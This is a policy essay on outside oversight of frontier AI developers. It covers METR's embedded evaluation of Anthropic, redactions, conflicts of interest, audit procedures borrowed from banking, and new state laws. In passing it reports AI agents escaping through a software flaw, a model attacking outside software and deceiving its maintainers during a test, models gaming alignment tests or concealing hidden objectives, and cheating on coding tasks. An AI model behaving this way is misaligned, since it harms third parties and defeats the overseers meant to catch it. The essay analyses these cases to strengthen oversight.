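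METR's assessment of research speed came out three weeks after the announcement about embedded access. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

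This is better than a veto, because Anthropic couldn't reverse or remove an unfavourable conclusion. But readers who disagree with METR can't easily check its reasoning. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't see which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

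Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a rival that learned which uses of AI had saved Anthropic the most time could copy them, and a faster race is one of the dangers the assessment was about. But the reason applies most strongly to the best evidence, since a more precise account of how AI speeds up research is more useful to competitors as well as to worried readers.

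Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping such details secret, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. An evaluator could help by judging whether each redaction was justified. Anthropic's framework requires this when the company must get a formal outside review. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

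Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He has a point, since before the assessment the public had little beyond Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. Anthropic had let METR see training data, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, though no law required it to. It would probably have shown METR less if it had expected all of this to be published.

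### Who pays, and who can end the work

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and it can't accept any made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR is therefore more financially independent than an ordinary auditor, which is paid by the company it audits.

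METR does accept free tokens from developers. According to Bot Mutiny, it used them mostly to analyse data during its work on Anthropic's research speed. METR could probably use some of its donations to buy tokens for public models, but it can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. This gives developers leverage over METR that doesn't appear in its finances.

One reader of METR's pilot report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The balance has probably shifted a little since then, because companies that have pledged to work with independent evaluators need at least one that the public will believe. But they can choose which evaluator to invite, and one that is hard on a company risks losing the next invitation to another organisation.

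Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part about as well as anyone could. Operational independence seems harder for an embedded team, which works on the company's hardware and in its offices for as long as the company permits.

### Friends, colleagues and auditors

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks on a regulator's behalf. The blogger Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have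 a conflict of interest, and argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

The last point is the strongest, because a bank that throws out its supervisors breaks the law, while Anthropic would only break a promise if it threw out its evaluators. The October terms, announced a month after Gyges wrote, removed the veto but left Anthropic free to end the arrangement. Amodei has asked for legislation requiring embedded evaluators, which would resolve this objection if it passed.

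Staffing is a more ordinary problem, since six people can't follow everything at a company as large as Anthropic. But the even smaller team that assessed research speed produced more evidence on it than anyone else outside the company. METR now has the money to hire, but it also has several other developers to watch.

METR can answer concerns about social ties by pointing out that it has publicly criticised Anthropic's survey and questioned whether the company was still below its own research threshold. Friends can be polite to each other and still publish findings like these. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. It also never presented itself as the kind of auditor Gyges had in mind. In an earlier forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide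 meaningful oversight.

A subtler risk is cultural capture, in which outside evaluators come to see a company's risks the way its staff do. Evaluators often have similar training and concerns to safety staff at AI companies, and an embedded team also hears the company's explanations every day. Evaluators may then overlook the same problems as the staff, even if nobody conceals anything.

Suppose a developer misses 20% of serious problems. If an outside evaluator independently misses 20% too, only 4% get past both. If the evaluator instead misses half of the problems the developer missed, 10% get past both. The evaluator's overall miss rate could still be 20% in the second case, but its review would prevent fewer failures. The remedy is to use several evaluators with different backgrounds, so Anthropic's work with SecureBio and Accenture may also help, provided they examine some of the same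 claims.

### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Gyges wanted a stronger auditor. Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, doubted that auditing is the right approach for now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argued that companies don't make structured claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and models may have learned to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

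An auditor of a bank's Level 3 assets works from a definition of fair value and rules about which inputs the bank may use. The AI industry would have to invent an equivalent definition and rules for loss of control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, looking for new evidence about the risk and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but would not need to rely on the investigators' judgment on every hard question.

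She gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Competitors learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, since sharing details privately is difficult both socially and legally. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one without anyone noticing.

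METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach came close to this standard. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Six weeks after she wrote this, her colleagues published the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. The subject may explain the difference. The public already knew about the break-in, and an account of how agents misbehaved helps a competitor less than an account of how a company speeds up its research.

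Cotra's argument is persuasive for open scientific questions, such as whether a model would resist control, but it applies less well to claims about facts inside a company. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on conversations with its outside contractors. An auditor could have discovered this without new science by asking for a list of every route to the models and checking whether the classifiers were running on each one. Auditors can do this kind of verification now if they have access, which matters more here than publicity.

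### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees to explain documents and mention ones it didn't know to ask for. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI dismissed him around the end of September 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

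Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

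In a joint letter published on 8 October, the fired OpenAI safety team members denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they also feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see.

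OpenAI responded that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the specific violations or link them to METR.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. Both accounts could be partly right, if Korbak did share something with METR that OpenAI's rules forbade. OpenAI did not visibly break with METR, whose report on weaknesses in the company's monitoring came out on 22 October. But that report described work from the summer, so it doesn't show how freely OpenAI's staff have spoken to METR since.

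Whoever is right, employees who believe a colleague lost his job for talking to an evaluator may answer only the required questions in future evaluations. An agreement that spells out what staff may share, and protects those who follow it, would make that belief less damaging. It would also protect the company, which could show exactly which rule someone had broken.

### Whether companies act on the findings

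Independent findings make a developer safer only if the developer acts on them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

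For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies didn't necessarily ignore all the findings in the 86%. The UK AI Security Institute tells developers privately about the jailbreaks it discovers, and a developer may fix one without announcing who found it. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace. But readers can't use an undisclosed fix to decide whether to trust the next safety claim. Regulators follow up on such findings at hospitals and airlines, and the researchers suggest that AI needs formal procedures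 for responding to findings and checking the repairs.

### What makes an outside result count as independent

An outside result counts as independent if the developer could not have stopped an unfavorable one. The evaluator must choose its own methods and control its conclusions, and the public must learn about any withdrawal or important redaction. By this standard, the conclusions of METR's November assessment were independent. A separate weakness is that others could not independently check its evidence.

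The independence a reader should demand also depends on what the evaluator found. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's risk is high. A strict evaluator would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high. A lenient evaluator, perhaps anxious to keep its access, would also report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, but 60% of the time when it is high.

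| | After a "low risk" verdict | After a "high risk" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict evaluator | 5% | 80% |
| Lenient evaluator | 14% | 67% |

The figures are the reader's new estimates of the chance that the risk is high. Bad news from either evaluator is informative, because even the lenient one rarely reports it without cause. Good news from the lenient evaluator barely changes the estimate. So METR's ties to Anthropic are a poor reason to dismiss its finding that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. Those ties matter more where METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, and a reader would most want to see the evidence Anthropic redacted when judging that conclusion.

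## Audit procedures that could force a developer to revise a safety claim

An AI developer can let an outsider publish an unfavourable finding and still leave its own risk rating unchanged. Accountants and bank supervisors face a similar problem when a company values assets with its own model, because the company may ignore evidence against that valuation. They use routine procedures that make an outdated figure harder to keep. The table adapts six of these procedures to safety claims.

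| Procedure | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity disclosure | The developer's assumptions, with a plausible range for each | The developer recalculates the risk across each range | A range for the stated risk, and the assumptions that matter most |
| Re-estimation | The evidence, without the developer's conclusion | People who don't gain from the answer make their own estimate | A second figure to set beside the first |
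| Reconciliation | The previous report and the new one | The developer gives a cause for every change | A list of steps from the old rating to the new one |
| Restatement | A past report, and facts the developer should have known at the time | The developer corrects the old rating | An accurate track record |
| Reassessment triggers | A list of events that would undermine a claim | Staff or outsiders report when one occurs | A claim that lapses until the developer reassesses it |
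| Back-testing | Forecasts the developer made in advance | An outsider compares them with what happened | A preset increase in the stated risk after too many misses |

### Showing which assumptions matter

IFRS 13 requires a company to list the unobservable inputs behind a Level 3 value and describe how they affect one another. If a reasonable alternative assumption would significantly change the value of a financial asset, the company must also disclose the effect and how it calculated it, according to the IFRS Foundation's text.

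Anthropic's estimate of the risk from novel biological weapons rests on three probabilities: that a group attempts a weapon, that the attempt succeeds, and that someone then uses it. Anthropic's ranges for the first two can each change the estimate tenfold, while its range for the third can change it only fourfold, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the first two. Those two are also connected, because more groups may think an attempt worthwhile if a better model makes success more likely. If the chance of success and the number of attempts both double, the overall risk rises fourfold, but a developer that varied one input at a time would report only a doubling.

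A developer could game this by choosing narrow ranges or by describing its inputs in words. Requiring numbers would prevent the second. Narrow ranges take longer to detect, but if outcomes fall inside a developer's 90% ranges only half the time, readers will know to widen them.

### Getting a second estimate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's work. They can rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or check whether the results support the conclusion. Assessors usually rerun only some tests, such as those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. Rerunning them can uncover scoring errors or show that a small change to a prompt alters the answer. The Forum also counts supplying expertise or staff as third-party assessment, so the term in a system card doesn't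 always mean that anyone checked a claim.

Rerunning a test repeats any bad assumption behind it. To give a second opinion, independent estimators would need to receive the evidence without the developer's conclusion and record their own figure before seeing the developer's. If the two figures differed by more than a preset amount, the more cautious one could apply until both sides had explained the difference.

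The developer could still influence the result by choosing what evidence to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The developer's own internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers they examine, could do some of this work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits at three levels: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's decision-making. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks. The paper cites a major model release about every 110 days, so an annual audit of one model could be three releases behind by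 the time of the next audit.

Internal auditors can see secrets that a company wouldn't show outsiders, and a systems audit tests whether controls work in live operation. Such an audit would have been useful at Anthropic, whose biology classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. They seem better suited to checking whether a safeguard is running than to judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

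### Accounting for every change

A company with Level 3 assets must explain how their total value changed between the start and end of the period. It reports gains and losses, purchases, sales, and transfers into and out of Level 3 separately, so it can't hide a loss behind new purchases. A developer could do the same with its stated risk. The figures here are invented:

| | Stated yearly risk |
|---|---|
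| Previous report | 2.0% |
| New jailbreaks | +1.0 |
| Better classifier | −0.5 |
| Narrower definition of serious misuse | −0.8 |
| New report | 1.7% |

Readers who saw only the first and last rows would think the danger had fallen, although it rose to 2.5% under the old definition. Anthropic narrowed its definitions of two thresholds in 2026, and a similar reconciliation would have shown whether its models had crossed either one as originally worded.

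Developers' own accounts of changes to their safety frameworks are often incomplete. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive frameworks. The developers' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes and did not mention 30% even vaguely. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

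Since version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision. These copies show all the changes but not which ones matter. Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list each change to a commitment, because they can meet the existing duties to justify a revision without saying exactly what they changed.

A developer could describe a weaker rule as a clarification, or credit its safeguards for a fall in reported risk that came from a new definition. This would be harder if it had to report the same period under both the old and new definitions.

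### Correcting past reports

The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* requires a company to apply a changed estimate from the current period onwards, but to correct a material error by restating its earlier figures. The standard defines an error as a failure to use, or a misuse of, reliable information that was available at the time and that the company could reasonably have been expected to obtain.

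Anthropic raised two risk ratings in August 2026, but only one had clearly been wrong when published. The February rating for known weapons was an error because Anthropic's classifiers were already off for contractors when it published the report, and it could have discovered this by checking. Anthropic was right to revise that rating. In July, Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. This was a reason to raise the misalignment rating from then on, but it didn't make the April rating an error. Anthropic also found earlier incidents in its own records. If any happened before the April report, a strict auditor might want that rating restated too.

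Restatement matters because readers judge a developer's next claim partly by its previous ones. A developer that treats every mistake as a new estimate makes its record look better than it is. But a developer that has to correct old reports in public has less reason to search its files for mistakes, so someone else should do part of the searching.

### Deciding when a claim lapses

A closing share price can be out of date within an hour if the company announces bad news after the market shuts. IFRS 13 therefore requires companies that use such prices to consistently apply a policy for identifying these events.

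Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse in a similar way. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If a condition changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until someone had reviewed it. Connecting the model to a new tool or relaxing a filter could be enough. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should count, and auditors could not keep up if they had to respond to every update.

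A developer's own claims could lapse for the same reasons, or after outside events such as a universal jailbreak or an attack by a model on a real third party. A lack of events can also be a warning, for example if a classifier that screens heavy traffic produces no flags for a month. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating ten days after the UK institute published its findings, so a short deadline for reassessment seems realistic.

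The developer could write a narrow list of the events that trigger a reassessment. Letting outsiders trigger one as well would address this. The developer could also do a cursory reassessment and reach the same answer, so the procedure could require it to publish what it re-examined.

### Testing forecasts against results

Banks that use their own models to decide how much capital to set aside must compare the models' forecasts with their trading results. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, established this rule. Each day, the bank calculates a loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over about 250 trading days.

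Under the 1996 rule, a bank calculated its required capital by multiplying its risk measure by at least 3, and more exceptions meant a higher multiplier. The last two columns give the chance of seeing at least the number of exceptions shown.

| Exceptions | Zone | Added to the multiplier | If the model is accurate | If losses exceed the forecast three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | | |
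| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off works well. If supervisors acted only on ten exceptions, they would miss a model whose forecasts failed three times as often as they should 78% of the time. If they always acted on five, they would penalise a bank with an accurate model about one year in nine. The committee therefore decided that in the yellow zone the multiplier rises unless the bank can show that it shouldn't. In the red zone the increase is automatic, except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

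The committee derived the first step, 0.40, from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a bell curve, the forecast has to be about 14% larger to cover 99%, and 14% of 3 is about 0.4.

The committee considered an exception most serious when it came from a basic fault in the model, such as a bank misreporting the positions of an overseas office. Anthropic's classifier gap was a similar fault because the estimate left out part of the business.

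The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same cut-offs. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so the maximum increase is still one third, and the yellow zone is now called amber. A day with missing data counts as an exception. Supervisors also test individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must use a standard formula instead of the bank's model.

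### An invented example

A hypothetical developer estimates a 2% yearly chance that an attacker gets sustained help past its biology safeguard. It forecasts that outside testers, working 1,000 hours a quarter, will find three serious breaks each quarter. If breaks occur independently at that average rate, the Basle Committee's statistical cut-offs put up to five breaks in the green zone, six to ten in the yellow zone, and 11 or more in the red zone. The developer agrees in advance to multiply its stated risk by 1.5 if testers find six breaks, to add 0.25 to the multiplier for each further break up to ten, and to use a multiplier of 3 in the red zone.

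In a hypothetical audit, the developer forecasts an average of three breaks and the testers find eight. The chance of finding eight or more was about 1% if the forecast was right, and about 26% if the true average was six. Six is twice the forecast, so the multiplier is 2 and the stated risk rises from 2% to 4%. If the developer had promised to restrict the model above 3%, it would now have to do so. It could argue that all eight breaks exploited a single flaw, but it would have to prove that.

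The multiplier is only a convention, and eight breaks don't prove that the risk has doubled. Its main advantage is that the developer accepted it before anyone knew the result.

One quarter provides little data. If the true average were six breaks, the developer would still stay in the green zone about 45% of the time. Counting breaks over four quarters, with the cut-offs recalculated, would reduce this to about 9%. The Basel rule also uses a full year of results, which supervisors update every quarter.

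The developer could cheat by forecasting ten breaks so that it never misses, although it would then have to explain why its stated risk was still so low. It could also define a serious break narrowly or give testers less time. An outsider should therefore count the breaks, and a quarter with too few testing hours could count as a miss, just as missing data does for a bank.

Back-testing compares a developer's past forecasts with what happened. It works for relatively frequent events that could precede a catastrophe, such as broken safeguards or unauthorised actions by a model, but catastrophes themselves are too rare to check estimates of their likelihood this way. If a developer is often wrong about the more frequent events, readers have reason to doubt its estimates for rarer ones. However, good forecasts of jailbreaks don't show that the developer understands who might build a weapon.

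### What auditors take on trust

Most of these procedures require access to a developer's non-public information. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, GovAI and Apollo Research, propose audits in which independent experts use such information to verify the developer's safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much its conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

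| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, mostly from the outside, and some internal information | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, internal records and staff interviews | That the parts they sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving them |
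| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a method of cheating unknown to the designers |

The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

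An AAL-1 audit of the public version of Claude would probably have missed Anthropic's classifier gap, because the classifiers worked on that version. AAL-2 auditors would have found the gap only if their sample included the contractors' platforms. An AAL-3 audit would have had those platforms in scope from the start.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which has access close to an employee's, has probably moved beyond AAL-1. Practice elsewhere lags further behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide that access. It also notes that companies and auditors have not yet put in place all the secure auditing that is possible.

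Auditors also need supervision. The United States created the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, which would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw auditors' credentials. It could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the conclusions. The government would approve its standards, and its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. Passing the necessary laws could take years, so in the meantime Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, investors and insurers will press developers to use credible auditors.

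### Objections and replies

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing the most capable models, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of behaviour can rule out a hidden objective, since a model could conceal it.

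Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to look inside the model. In one study they cite, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers, with a 1% false-positive rate. But independent assessors rarely have the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't yet enough on their own. A detector that works on known kinds of deception may miss a new kind.

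Several of these procedures don't need a shared standard. A reconciliation compares a developer's report with its previous one, and back-testing compares its forecasts with its results. Bank supervisors, for example, can count a bank's exceptions without deciding which bank has the best model. Back-testing doesn't help with hidden objectives, since a forecast that a model has none may look right until the model acts on one. Developers should label claims about hidden objectives as internal estimates and give them a wide range.

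An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope the company will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they check, they can end up approving claims without proper scrutiny. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay instead. If five developers each needed $5 million of auditing a year, the levy would have to raise only $25 million a year. Little evidence so far shows which arrangement works best. None of them guarantees auditors access to unreleased models, and even METR depends on developers for it.

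Audits can also reassure people too much. A company could advertise a three-week AAL-1 audit as proof that its models are safe, and few customers would read the limitations. Developers may also work towards what auditors measure, for example by fixing only the kinds of jailbreak that testers look for. It would help to print the conclusion beside the assurance level, the expiry conditions and what the audit could not detect, and to let auditors change their tests. Some readers would still be overconfident, and an audit that leads a developer to relax its other precautions could do more harm than good.

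Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think the whole effort to evaluate models is harmful. In their view, evaluations can prevent a disaster only if the law requires developers to act on the results, and the money and talent spent on evaluations would do more good in the campaign for such laws. They also object that evaluators let a developer continue until somebody proves its model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove it is safe. Evaluators who need access from developers may avoid talking about extinction, and the public may take their silence as a sign that the danger isn't urgent.

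Evaluations achieve little if companies can ignore them, and the Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the serious findings it examined. It is harder to know whether evaluations delay regulation. Legislators can more easily require a test that already exists, but they may also decide that voluntary tests make a law unnecessary.

The objection about the burden of proof applies to many current evaluations, but not to every possible design. In the yellow zone, the bank must show that its model is sound. A safety claim that lapses after a trigger, or a risk estimate that rises automatically after too many breaks, would put the same burden on a developer. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks development should stop until developers can prove their models safe, because a bank in the yellow zone can keep trading.

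The Basel rule also works because a supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement or stop the bank from using its model. A developer that voluntarily adopts a similar rule can rewrite it before it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

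## Who can compel a revision: laws, courts, investors and insurers

A developer can't drop a law the way it can drop an audit rule it adopted voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the European Union began enforcing its own rules in August 2026. The American laws mostly let officials check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. They also prohibit false statements, including false safety claims, but excuse honest and reasonable mistakes. Consumer protection suits, investors and insurers can also put pressure on a developer, even without an AI statute.

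### California: a framework the developer writes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for its most capable models and comply with it (reprinted in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty.

SB 53 turns a developer's promises into legal duties but lets the developer choose what to promise. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law required it only to publish the change and its reasons.

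Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All of this evidence comes from the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is limited so far, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or authorise the state to test a model. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

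### When a false claim breaks the law

SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same rule. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could therefore be liable for a careless estimate that it honestly believed, but would not be liable for a careful estimate that turned out to be wrong. The accounting test for an error is similar.

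In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low" while its classifiers were off for contractors. The company apparently didn't know about the gap, so a court reviewing the rating would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked. Anthropic later raised the rating, but that wouldn't settle the question.

The rule also has a high threshold, because a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rule probably wouldn't cover a misleading figure for how often a model cheats on coding tasks. None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to correct a statement that was reasonable when made. But a developer that repeats the claim in its next system card is making a new statement, which must be reasonable given the newer evidence.

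According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to add the exception for good faith and reduce the maximum penalty from $10 million. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that even the final rule rewards companies for avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. That concern is fair for interviews and blog posts, but weaker for large developers' releases, because those developers have to publish their assessments and the results.

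### Incidents that a developer need not report

Real incidents can contradict a safety claim, and all three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But a theft of the model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident can also count without physical harm if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

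Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether agents that escape through a software flaw have deceived their developer. Mythos 5 did deceive people during the UK institute's test, but they were maintainers of an outside project.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity. The claim fits Anthropic's cases better, since nobody detected them until the company searched its records months later.

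Employees could fill some of this gap. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so even if Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is right, the provision wouldn't obviously protect conversations with METR.

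### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. The office can write rules and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information. It could perhaps ask developers to reconcile each risk rating with the previous one. The Act doesn't authorise it to test models or order a developer to change a rating.

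Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit from 2028. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

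*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's audit as a compliance audit, which it mainly is. A developer could pass by perfectly following a weak framework. But the section of the law that the auditor checks also prohibits false statements, so a diligent auditor could ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds for a "very low" risk rating, though a cautious one might only confirm that someone had signed the assessment. The law requires auditors to use generally accepted standards and best practices, but the industry has not yet agreed on standards for testing its most capable models.

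The developer also chooses the auditor and redacts the report before sending it to the state, although it must describe and justify the redactions. A bad audit doesn't automatically lead to a penalty or a new risk rating; the attorney general would still have to sue.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard because developers operate their models nationwide. If so, the Illinois audit also matters in the rest of the country.

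### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outsiders judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

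Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own framework, much as in Illinois. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't suppress or redact it first.

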